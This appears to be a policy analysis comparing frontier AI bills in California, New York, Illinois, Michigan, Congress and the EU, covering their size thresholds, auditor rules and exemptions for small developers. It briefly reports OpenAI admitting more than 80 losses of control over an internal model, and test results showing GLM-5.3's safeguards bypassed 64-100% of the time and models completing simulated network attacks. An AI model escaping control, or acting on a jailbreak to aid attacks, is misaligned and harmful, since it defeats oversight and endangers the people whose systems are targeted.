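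| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Whether the developer follows its own framework | Nothing until the next yearly audit |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | The developer, from licensed firms | Whether its precautions are adequate | The verifier could have seen the records and recommended a correction |
| AEGIS Act | The developer, from registered firms | The developer and its models | The evaluator could have seen the records, but a judge would almost certainly not have ordered a halt |
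| White House accord | The developer | Whether its internal controls work | A warning to the board's committee |

Both the FRONTIER Act and AEGIS would have let an outsider see OpenAI's records and required that outsider to judge them. Bullock thinks AEGIS is better on this point because it specifies that developers employ auditors continuously and has better rules on the auditors' access to information. None of the four would have readily allowed anyone outside OpenAI to order it to stop the test at that point.

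### Evidence that would settle it

Illinois could run the most useful experiment once audits begin in 2028, by choosing and paying a second team to repeat a sample of them, as in Gujarat. If the second team kept finding broken promises that the first had missed, the state should stop letting developers choose their auditors. If the two teams mostly agreed, the case for a government inspectorate would be weaker, at least for checking compliance.

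California's first yearly totals of reported incidents will test whether incident reporting works. OpenAI alone has admitted to more than 80 losses of control. If the total for the whole industry is close to zero, either SB 53's definition of an incident is too narrow or companies are not complying. Attorney General Bonta could find out which by comparing OpenAI's incidents with the text of the law.

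One could test private verifiers' skill by giving one of them and CAISI the same model, with the same access, and comparing the dangers they find. The best measure of the power to act early is the time between a company's first internal warning and the first outside order to change course. At OpenAI, more than six months have passed since late May, and no court has yet ordered anything.

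## How bills exempt smaller developers, and why

Most AI companies will never have to hire an auditor or a verifier, because frontier AI bills exempt them. Legislators decide which developers to cover by four measures: the computation used to train a model, the cost of that computation, the developer's revenue, and its spending on AI development. A bill that uses only computation, such as the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, covers everyone who trains a large enough model. That act would require any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to submit its models for testing by the Department of Energy, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Most other American frontier bills add a financial test, so that the heaviest duties fall on companies that can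 afford them.

### Estimating training computation

The six in the rule of thumb for training computation is the number of operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more:

training computation ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 1 trillion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is 20% above the usual American threshold.

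The word "active" matters because many models use only some of their parameters for each token. If a model has 5 trillion parameters but uses 200 billion per token, only the 200 billion go into the formula. Training it on the same 20 trillion tokens would take 2.4 × 10^25 operations, which is below the American threshold but above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

Outsiders often don't know how many parameters a model has, but they can estimate its training compute from the hardware instead. They multiply the number of chips, their top speed, the share of that speed they reach in practice, and the training time. For example, 20,000 chips with a top speed of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that speed for 150 days, perform about 10^26 operations. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models accept estimates based on either parameters or hardware.

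The formula covers only the main training run. The Illinois law and the July FRONTIER text from the U.S. House of Representatives also count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its scores. A model that took 8 × 10^25 operations in its main run and 4 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning would therefore be a frontier model.

### Cost, revenue and spending tests

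SB 1047 would have covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. If a chip rents for $2 an hour and sustains 5 × 10^14 operations a second, 10^26 operations cost about $111 million, so the two tests cover nearly the same models. If the price of computation halved, $100 million would buy about 1.8 × 10^26 operations, and the bill would have covered only models trained with more than that. A cost test therefore exempts larger and larger models as computation gets cheaper.

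Michigan's HB 4668 uses spending, not the amount of computation, to decide which developers it covers. According to CSIS, it covers a developer that spent more than $5 million on computing for a model and more than $100 million on computing for all its models over the previous 12 months. The $5 million threshold seems intended to cover models like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reportedly cost $6 million to train. The $100 million threshold also counts spending on the many experiments that come before a cheap final run.

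In California, New York and Illinois, a developer is "large" and carries the heavier duties if its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. California legislators first proposed a threshold of $100 million and raised it to meet opponents' objections, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). Future of Privacy Forum explains that the revenue test determines only which developers are large, so a smaller company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations still has some duties.

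Utah's HB 286, which died in the state Senate in 2026, would have used the same computation and revenue tests and added one based on user numbers. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), large developers would have needed a child protection plan for any chatbot with 1 million monthly users that minors could foreseeably reach.

A revenue test can exempt a laboratory that has raised a lot of money but sells nothing. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, raised $1 billion in 2024 without a product. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have exempted any company with revenue of $50 million or less, and *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) puts the draft's threshold for large developers at $500 million a year. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on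 the FRONTIER Act, objected that a rich laboratory with no revenue could train frontier models without any obligations under that draft.

The July FRONTIER text fixes part of this problem. Its lowest tier has no money test, and each of its two higher tiers requires both a minimum revenue and a minimum amount of AI spending. Only spending on developing, training, modifying, securing or evaluating AI qualifies, so the cost of running a finished model for customers apparently doesn't count. A laboratory that had spent $5 billion but earned nothing would stay in the lowest tier, with no duty to publish a safety framework or have an audit.

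Anthropic's June policy framework (2026) handles this better by requiring only one of the two. Its rules would apply above 10^25 operations, to any developer with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research and development budget above $1 billion. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the company's draft AEGIS Act as that framework in bill form, and CNA reports that an Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters much the same.

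The table gives the AEGIS draft the framework's tests. "Revenue" means the whole company's revenue except where the table says otherwise.

| Measure | Training computation | Money test | Duties of a developer that fails the money test |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Over 10^26, or at least 3 × 10^25 spent on fine-tuning a covered model | Over $100 million in computing, or over $10 million for fine-tuning | None |
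| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million in revenue last year | Lighter duties |
| New York RAISE Act, original | Over 10^26, or a model distilled from a frontier model | Over $100 million in computing, or over $5 million for a distilled model; the developer must also have spent over $100 million in total | None |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million in revenue last year | Lighter duties |
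| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million in revenue last year | Lighter duties |
| Michigan HB 4668 | No test | Over $5 million in computing for the model and over $100 million for all models in 12 months | None |
| EU AI Act | 10^23 for basic duties; 10^25, or designation by the AI Office, for the heaviest | No test | Not applicable |
| AEGIS draft | Over 10^25 | Over $500 million a year in AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year in AI research and development | None |
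| FRONTIER Act: frontier developer | Over 10^26 | No test | Not applicable |
| FRONTIER Act: large developer | Over 10^26 | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, over 36 months | The frontier developer's duties |
| FRONTIER Act: very large developer | Over 10^26 | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, over 36 months | The large developer's duties |

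The original RAISE Act mentions distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. CSIS thinks New York legislators added it because of DeepSeek-R1 and then dropped it because other techniques might also produce small but powerful models.

The FRONTIER Act's revenue tests cover three years, so a company meets the $50 million test with average revenue of about $17 million a year, and the $5 billion test with about $1.7 billion a year. The spending tests will usually determine a developer's tier. *Congress moves at tech pace* puts roughly five companies in the top tier.

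The periods also affect how soon a growing company takes on the duties. If a company's revenue rises from $80 million in 2027 to $600 million in 2028, it becomes a large developer in California only in January 2029. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company would check on the first day of every month whether it qualified as large. Once it first did, it would have 90 days to publish a framework, hire an auditor and register.

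### Four invented developers

Four examples show how the tests work together. They use the same computing price as before, $2 an hour for a chip that sustains 5 × 10^14 operations a second.

- A university laboratory trains a model with 30 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens. This takes 3.6 × 10^23 operations and costs about $400,000.
- A start-up trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, for about $222 million. It earns $80 million a year and has spent $500 million on AI over 36 months.
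- A fine-tuning firm adds 10^23 operations, for about $111,000, to another company's model, which originally took 2 × 10^26. The firm earns $30 million a year.
- A large company trains a model with 10^27 operations, for about $1.1 billion. It earns $20 billion a year and has spent $30 billion on AI over 36 months.

| Measure | University laboratory | Start-up | Fine-tuning firm | Large company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
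| SB 1047 | None | All duties | None | All duties |
| SB 53, amended RAISE Act and SB 315 | None | Basic model report and incident reports | None | All duties |
| Original RAISE Act | None | All duties | None | All duties |
| Michigan HB 4668 | None | All duties | None | All duties |
| EU AI Act | Technical documents and a copyright policy, unless the model is only for research | All duties | None | All duties |
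| AEGIS draft | None | None | None | All duties |
| FRONTIER Act | None | Lowest tier | Probably none | All three tiers |

The bills differ most in how they treat the start-up. It would have had the same duties as the large company under SB 1047, but would have none under the AEGIS draft, because it earns too little and spends only about $167 million a year on AI. The money test in Anthropic's proposal exempts the start-up completely, even though the proposal's computation threshold is stricter, at a tenth of California's.

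In California, the start-up must publish a report when it releases the model, must tell the state about critical safety incidents, and may not retaliate against whistleblowers. The report only has to cover basic facts, such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Only large developers have to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would require a model report to list the risk assessments the developer made under its safety framework, but a start-up in the lowest tier would not need a framework, so its report, too, might contain no risk assessments.

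The federal FRONTIER Act gives small frontier developers duties similar to those in the state laws, but it is harder on them because its civil penalties apply to them too. In California, New York and Illinois, only large developers face civil penalties, so the start-up would risk none for ignoring its duties. Under the FRONTIER Act, it could owe up to $1 million a day, and eighty days at that rate would equal its yearly revenue.

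Under Michigan's 12-month period, the start-up is covered in the year it trains its model. If it trained nothing expensive the next year, it would apparently no longer be covered, even if millions of people were still using the model.

The fine-tuning firm's status depends largely on whether the computation used to train the original model counts toward its own total. In California it does not, because a frontier developer must itself have used more than 10^26 operations. SB 1047 would have left responsibility for a lightly modified model with the original developer. In Europe, the Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as a new provider if it uses more than about a third of the original computation. Here that would be about 6.7 × 10^25 operations, far more than the 10^23 the firm used.

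The FRONTIER Act is less clear than California's wording. It defines a frontier developer as one that has trained a frontier model "using" enough computing, and it counts the original training run together with any fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The natural reading is that the firm must have used that much computing itself, but a cautious lawyer could read the text as adding another company's original training run to the firm's own fine-tuning. Thousands of companies fine-tune models that others have published, so the sponsors should copy California's wording.

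The large company meets every test. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would have to publish model reports and report incidents, as the start-up would. Like other large developers, it would also have to publish a framework, have a yearly audit, register, and report on the risks of models it uses internally. As a very large developer, it would also have to retain a licensed verifier.

A company might try to escape the money tests by putting its AI laboratory in a subsidiary with little revenue. To prevent this, the bills combine the figures for affiliated companies. But the FRONTIER Act defines an affiliate as a company that controls another, or is under its control, "through an intermediary". Read literally, that definition leaves out a subsidiary that the parent owns directly, though a court might well read it more broadly. California avoids the problem by covering both direct and indirect control.

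### Fixed costs and what compliance costs

The main reason for exempting small developers is that much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A safety framework takes about as long to write for a company with 100,000 customers as for one with 100 million. If compliance takes five staff at $300,000 each and a $1 million audit, it costs $2.5 million a year. That is 3.1% of revenue for a start-up that takes in $80 million a year and 0.0125% for a company that takes in $20 billion, so the start-up's share is 250 times as large.

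But the cost of training may be a better comparison than revenue. The start-up had $222 million to spend on a single training run, and $2.5 million is about 1% of that. Staff may be harder to spare than money. If the start-up has 50 researchers, assigning five to compliance takes a tenth of them away from other work.

Few public estimates exist of what a frontier AI law costs a developer. The largest figure in the American debate is for federal savings. In November 2025, Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which he expects because companies would adopt AI faster. The estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.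 It covers state AI laws of every kind, so it doesn't show what SB 53 costs a start-up.

CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, argues that inconsistent state rules cost smaller businesses the most and could lead some services to leave states where compliance is too hard (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This worry is reasonable for laws on how ordinary businesses use AI, but it applies much less to frontier laws, because almost no small business trains a model with 10^26 operations.

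A 2021 study for the European Commission, led by the Centre for European Policy Studies, gives more detailed figures, but for different duties. The researchers listed the tasks that the proposed AI Act would require, estimated the hours each would take and multiplied them by labor costs. They estimated that a company selling high-risk AI without a quality management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it. These forecasts were made before the Act passed and concern uses such as hiring and credit scoring. They still suggest that the fixed costs of compliance can be trivial for a large company but too much for a firm of ten people.

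The best evidence on how compliance costs vary with company size comes from outside AI. The economists Francesco Trebbi, Miao Ben Zhang and Michael Simkovic used data on jobs and tasks in American workplaces to estimate how much employers spend on complying with regulation. The average firm spent between 1.3% and 3.3% of its wage bill. The share was highest for firms with around 500 employees, probably because the smallest firms are exempt from many rules and the largest spread the fixed costs over more workers. If frontier AI follows the same pattern, companies just above the exemption will bear the heaviest burden relative to their size. The FRONTIER Act's tiers should soften this by adding duties in steps.

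### Entry, research and a short list of companies

Exemptions also protect new competitors. A few former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it now makes some of the strongest models. If the founders had needed a framework, an auditor and a registration before their first large training run, investors might have been slower to back them. New developers give customers more choice, and some will try safety methods that established companies have ignored. This argument supports delaying the requirements more than it supports a permanent exemption, since a new company needs relief most in its early years.

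Universities need protection for a different reason. They train models to study them, and they usually have no product revenue to pay for compliance. At present the computation test provides nearly all of that protection, because few universities could spend $111 million on a training run. A revenue test would not help them much, because SB 53 counts gross revenue of every kind, and many research universities take in more than $500 million a year from tuition, hospitals and grants. If one of them trained a frontier model, it would therefore count as a large developer.

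The original RAISE Act exempted accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research. The EU AI Act excludes models that exist solely for scientific research and development. SB 53 helps researchers differently, by setting up a consortium to create CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research and safety testing. If public clusters become large enough to train frontier models, legislators will have to decide whether a university's model is any safer than a company's.

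Covering fewer developers also helps regulators. The federal testing body CAISI could pay for roughly 40 people on a budget of $10 million. If it had to watch five developers, it could assign eight people to each. With 50 developers, it would have less than one person for each, and nobody would get to know any company well. Rep. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who sponsors the FRONTIER Act, defends its tiers by arguing that oversight should focus on a handful of companies, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That focus works only if those companies account for most of the danger, which critics of size tests dispute.

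Exemptions also make a bill easier to pass, since fewer companies have a reason to oppose it. By July 2025, the leading state bills in California, New York and Michigan required only major developers to publish a safety protocol. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes the wider shift in these bills from liability toward transparency partly to the controversy over SB 1047.

### The EU's reliefs for small firms

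The EU does not exempt small developers from its rules on general-purpose models. A company with 20 employees that trains a model using more than 10^25 operations has the same main duties as Google: evaluating the model, reducing its risks, reporting incidents and protecting it from theft. The company can argue to the Commission that its model poses no systemic risk despite the amount of computation used, but the argument has to be about the model, not the company's size.

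The EU AI Act makes compliance easier for small and medium-sized firms, which have fewer than 250 staff and either no more than €50 million in yearly turnover or no more than €43 million in assets. They get free, priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test AI under official supervision. Those that sell high-risk systems can use simplified technical documents and pay lower fees for conformity assessments. For general-purpose models, the reporting commitments in the code of practice must take account of each developer's size and capacity. CSIS notes that any developer that signs the code can also skip an outside evaluation if it cannot find qualified evaluators. This option may be most useful to small developers.

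Small firms also get lower maximum fines for most violations. The Act usually sets the maximum as a percentage of turnover or a fixed sum, whichever is higher, but for small firms it is whichever is lower. If the limits are 3% and €15 million, a company with €20 million in turnover would owe at most €600,000. But in the Act as adopted in 2024, this rule does not apply to fines for developers of general-purpose models, which are set out in a separate clause. The same company could in theory owe €15 million, three quarters of its yearly turnover, for breaking the rules on those models, although the Commission must keep fines proportionate.

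The invented start-up would probably get none of these reliefs. Its $80 million in revenue is above the turnover limit, and a company that can pay for a $222 million training run is likely to have more than €43 million in assets. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending several of the reliefs to companies with up to 750 staff and €150 million in turnover, which could include the start-up. It would still have every safety duty that applies to the large company.

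## The case against exemptions based on size

Some critics of size-based exemptions think they leave out dangerous models, because a developer can reach a dangerous capability while staying below the thresholds for computation or spending. Others think even tiered rules protect companies like Google and OpenAI, because a growing rival takes on new duties just as it starts to compete with them. Lowering the thresholds would cover more of the dangerous models, but more young companies would then need an auditor.

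### Newsom's objection

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, asked whether a law should depend on the cost and computation used to develop a model or on the system's actual risks. He warned that "smaller, specialized models" might prove at least as dangerous as those the bill covered. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether people used a model in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. It applied strict standards, he added, to even the most basic functions of a large system. He wrote that any California law should be based on evidence about how AI capabilities are developing.

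These objections imply different changes to the law. If small models are dangerous, it should cover more developers, but if the problem is strict rules for harmless uses, it should cover fewer activities. Rules about use also do little against criminals. In response to the veto, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that it makes no sense to let companies develop unsafe systems and then restrict their use, because nobody can enforce those limits on the users, let alone on the systems. He is right about a terrorist with a downloaded model, though a hospital or a bank would probably obey.

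A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and added a revenue test. His point about small models applies to SB 53 at least as well as to the bill he vetoed.

### How a smaller model catches up

One method is distillation. Suppose a model with 500 billion active parameters generates 10 billion tokens of worked solutions. Each token takes about two operations per active parameter, or 10^22 operations in all. Training a student model with 50 billion active parameters on the solutions takes another 3 × 10^21. The total is less than a seven-thousandth of the American threshold and costs about $14,000 at the computing price in the earlier examples. The student needs its own basic training first, but it can then learn the teacher's skills cheaply.

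Distillation is common. Fortune (2026) reports that Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to generate early training data for its own Inkling model. The White House has claimed that Moonshot built the later Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable, though some experts are skeptical, according to Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI*.

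Better algorithms also reduce the computation a developer needs. Moonshot says that changes to model design and training made Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to train as its predecessor. With that gain, a result that used to take 10^26 operations would take 4 × 10^25. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, told the World Economic Forum that the company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute", Fortune reports, because US export controls had cut Chinese developers off from the best chips.

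Much recent progress has come from post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow a model's main training run. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* discusses figures OpenAI published on how well its models predict text before post-training. The figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from post-training and the shift to models that reason at length. Since GPT-5.3, the main training run has again produced large gains. Most of the American laws count post-training toward the threshold, so they cover some of this progress, but only when the total exceeds the threshold.

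Exemptions based on size do not count the computation people spend when they use a model. In tests by the British and American governments, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, an attacker who can try 22 times has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. Ten attempts give only a very rough estimate of the true rate, and a real company might notice the first few failures. But an attacker can improve the odds by running the same model more times, and can easily tell when a break-in has succeeded.

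### Models below the line

The Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. The company attributed every gain over GLM-5.2 to post-training on the same base model, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). The Commerce Department's testers at CAISI then called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far.

GLM-5.3 may have used less than a tenth of the 10^26 operations that would make it a frontier model in California. Its predecessor GLM-5, from February 2026, has 40 billion active parameters, and Z.ai trained it on 28.5 trillion tokens. That comes to about 6.8 × 10^24 operations, which is below even the EU's threshold. If GLM-5.3's base model is about the same size, it would reach California's threshold only if post-training took more than thirteen times as much computation as the main run.

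Epoch AI estimated that only three models were above the American threshold of 10^26 as of May 2026, according to CSIS. The same estimate put about eighteen above 10^25, down from more than 30 in Epoch AI's June 2025 count. The count should not fall over time, because the amount of computation already used to train a model cannot decrease, so the two counts probably include different sets of models. Either way, a bill with a threshold of 10^26 covers very few models, and possibly none of the leading open-weight ones.

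### The gap between open-weight and closed models

Open-weight models are a useful test of size thresholds because many of their developers have less computing power and revenue than OpenAI or Anthropic. But not all of these models are small, so the gap between open and closed models shows how quickly other developers catch up with the leaders and does not directly measure how dangerous a small model can be.

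Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each leading open-weight model's score on a general index and looked up when a public closed model first reached that score. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, averaged the gap on Epoch AI's own index over several months. Lee and Barry (2026) compared hacking ability in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, as did Britain's AI Security Institute in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. CAISI's estimate comes from The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

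| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Overall | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Overall | Ergo (Amazon) | 177 days |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | Overall | Average of the best models since January | 4 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 6–7 months |
| CAISI, September 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | About 4 months |
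| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |

The two estimates for GLM-5.3 differ by at least two months, which suggests how much they depend on the choice of tests. Public tests probably overstate open models' abilities, since developers can train for them. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison across 17 benchmarks, found open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. All these estimates also leave out the stronger models that companies have not released.

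The gap between Chinese and American developers may be growing again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Chinese developers could fall up to nine months behind, as the United States restricts their access to rented chips and American companies make distillation harder. Even nine months is short compared with the time Congress takes to amend a law.

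Some tests show much larger differences in hacking ability than a gap of a few months suggests. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in the simulated network attack, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On a separate set of 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 never took full control of the target, but the best models did so about 20 times.

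Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos model, The Straits Times reports. The security firm Irregular found a wider gap. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 attack scenarios at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment.

### Whether Moonshot would meet the tests

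The revenue tests might not matter for Moonshot, because its models may be below the computation threshold. Its Kimi K2, from 2025, has a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active, and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* puts the Kimi K3 download at about 1.56 terabytes in a format that uses roughly half a byte per parameter, so K3 has about three trillion parameters. If Moonshot tripled both the active parameters and the training text, K3's main training run took about 2.7 × 10^25 operations, enough to trigger the EU's heaviest duties but none of California's.

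Even if K3.1 Pro did pass 10^26, Moonshot would count as a large developer in California this year only if its 2025 revenue exceeded $500 million. It very probably fell short. Reliable figures are scarce, but The Decoder describes it as a start-up with roughly 300 employees, so it would have needed revenue of about $1.7 million per employee. Its 2026 revenue, which decides its status from January, could be much higher, since Kimi K3 attracted so many customers that the company had to pause new subscriptions.

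Under the July FRONTIER text, Moonshot would easily meet the large tier's revenue threshold of $50 million over three years. The tier also requires $1 billion in spending on AI development, which Moonshot may or may not have reached. Moonshot would almost certainly not qualify for the top tier, so it would not need a verifier.

Z.ai reported revenue of about 312 million yuan ($43 million) for 2024 in its stock market filings. Its revenue would have had to grow more than elevenfold in a year for it to count as a large developer in California.

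A lower threshold would still be hard to enforce against foreign developers. The Office of Rep. Trahan defines a frontier developer as any entity in "interstate or foreign commerce", which would include Moonshot and Z.ai. But an American official would struggle to inspect an office in Beijing or collect a penalty from a company with few assets in the United States.

### What size tests still do well

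A developer knows roughly how much computation it will use before training begins, so it can tell whether the law will apply before there is a model to test. Size is also a reasonable guide to who will reach a dangerous capability first. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which it calls the first model able to build sophisticated hacking tools by itself. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Those defenders had about four months before Z.ai released a comparable model.

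The strongest open models are also large. One recommended setup for Kimi K3 needs at least 64 specialized chips, according to Tom's Hardware. On the index that Tom's Hardware cites, the best open model that fits on one server was 10 points behind the leader, and the best one that runs on a single chip was 23 points behind.

However, the leading companies' precautions do not carry over to the companies that follow them. In Anthropic's tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the model's developer, but Irregular also found that the model refused none of its offensive tasks. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes that users had not yet received into working attacks, for about $1,000 each. Epoch AI had found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics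 card matched the frontier within a year. A law that covers only the leading companies therefore delays the risk by perhaps four to twelve months, and somebody has to use that time to fix the software.

### The incumbency objection

The opposite complaint is that tiers do not protect challengers enough. A large company already has lawyers, security staff and a relationship with an auditor. A challenger has to find all of these when its revenue or spending crosses a threshold, and it waits behind clients who pay more and come back every year. The opinion newsletter amuse on X compares this with a bridge inspection law under which only three firms qualify to inspect and every appointment takes nine months, so the shortage of inspectors works like a ban.

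Waiting for an audit could cost a company far more than the audit itself. If the wait were nine months, a company that had just become large under the July FRONTIER text would miss its 90-day deadline by about 180 days and, at $1 million a day, could owe $180 million. The attorney general would probably not seek that much from a company that was trying to comply, but investors would have to consider the possibility.

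Companies respond to size thresholds. France imposes extra labor rules on firms with 50 or more employees, and the economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found in 2016 that an unusually large number of French firms stay just below that size. An AI company with eager investors is unlikely to hold its revenue at $499 million to stay under a $500 million threshold. It could more easily stay under a threshold of 10^26 operations by stopping a training run at 9.9 × 10^25 and putting the rest of its effort into better data.

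The tiers answer part of the objection. Compared with a law that treats all developers alike, they favor challengers, and even amuse on X concedes that a "garage lab" would not face a federal licensing board on its first day. Compliance costs are also modest. At the $2.5 million a year in the earlier example, a company at California's revenue threshold would spend half a percent of its revenue on compliance. Three years of compliance would cost less than 1% of the $1 billion in spending that places a developer in the FRONTIER Act's large tier.

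Congress could address the shortage of auditors directly. The newsletter proposes that assessors publish their waiting times and give written reasons when they reject a developer, and that developers be allowed to take valid evidence from one assessor to another. The FRONTIER Act already requires a yearly federal report on the market for verifiers, but the report will not increase their number. Congress could also suspend a developer's deadline while no licensed auditor can take on the developer. The developer should still have to report incidents during that time, since reporting doesn't require an auditor.

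### Triggers based on tested capabilities

A law could apply its heavier duties to any model that shows dangerous abilities in testing, whoever made it. This approach comes closest to Newsom's demand to regulate actual risks. It would also spare a company that trains an enormous model to predict the weather, if testing found no dangerous abilities.

Choosing the test and the threshold is difficult. In the simulated network attack, the two best closed models succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts and Kimi K3 in one. A trigger at a 50% success rate would cover those two and exempt K3, while a trigger at 10% would cover all three. The results also depend on the tester's effort, because a model given more time or better tools will do better, so a developer that wanted a low score could test carelessly. A model that scores below the trigger may also exceed it later, after someone has fine-tuned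 it, as GLM-5.3's gains from post-training suggest.

OpenAI has proposed comparing frontier models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity alone is a poor trigger for regulation because it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, despite almost three years of progress in what OpenAI's models could do.

Testing every model would be wasteful. It would be better to use a low threshold for training compute, such as 10^25 operations, to decide which models need testing, and to use the test results to decide which developers take on the expensive duties. The developer of a harmless model would then face only one round of tests. But if the estimate of GLM-5.3's training compute is right, that model falls below even this threshold, so officials would also need the power to test smaller models they had reason to think were dangerous.

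### Regulating the company

Dean Ball, whose federal draft appears above, and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment that the law should cover companies with very large AI research budgets, whatever models they train. Many of the risks come from a company's overall conduct, including how well it guards its weights, how it uses unreleased models and whether managers listen to safety staff. A rule that applied to the whole company would have covered OpenAI's internal research model without any argument about how much computation the model took.

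Spending is harder to disguise than the details of one training run, and a company can see months ahead that it will cross a spending threshold, which helps with the incumbency objection. But a spending threshold worsens the problem Newsom raised, because a cheap and dangerous model from a small company stays outside the law. It works best as an addition to a model test. The AEGIS draft moves slightly toward this by accepting either revenue or research spending, though it still requires more than 10^25 operations.

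### Designation and changing the thresholds

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission, through its AI Office, can designate an individual model as a systemic risk even if it was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. It can do so on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. It must consider criteria such as the model's size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy and number of users. The Act presumes that a model has wide reach if it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The developer can ask for a new assessment six months after the designation.

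Designation would suit a model like GLM-5.3, but it cannot bring back weights that are already public. It also gives officials a lot of discretion, so an American version would need the same safeguards against favoritism and retaliation as a licensing law.

Changing the general threshold is slower but treats all developers alike. The EU Act lets the Commission raise or lower its threshold as algorithms improve and hardware becomes more efficient. California's SB 53 has the state technology department recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

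Under the July FRONTIER text, the Under Secretary can raise but not lower the thresholds for revenue, spending and computation. That works against the aim the Office of Rep. Trahan describes, "to reach the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk". Descriptions of Trahan's November revision mention no power to lower the thresholds, but its text is not yet public.

The sponsors could fix this by replacing "increase" with "adjust". They should also require the Under Secretary to publish the evidence for each change and give newly covered companies time to prepare, since a sudden cut in the computation threshold could make the bill apply to developers that had planned to stay below it.

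### What exempt developers still owe

A small developer that is exempt from a frontier AI law can still be sued for negligence or a defective product, and the FRONTIER Act expressly preserves laws that apply to everyone. Neither California's AB 316, which stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, nor the proposed AI LEAD Act has a size test. Illinois SB 3444 would have left small developers more exposed to liability than large ones, because its immunity applied only to models above its computation or cost threshold.

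A developer cannot defend itself simply by saying that the statute did not require a precaution. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios, although no statute required them and few tugs carried them. A court could similarly compare an exempt start-up's precautions with those of larger developers, while allowing for the difference in resources.

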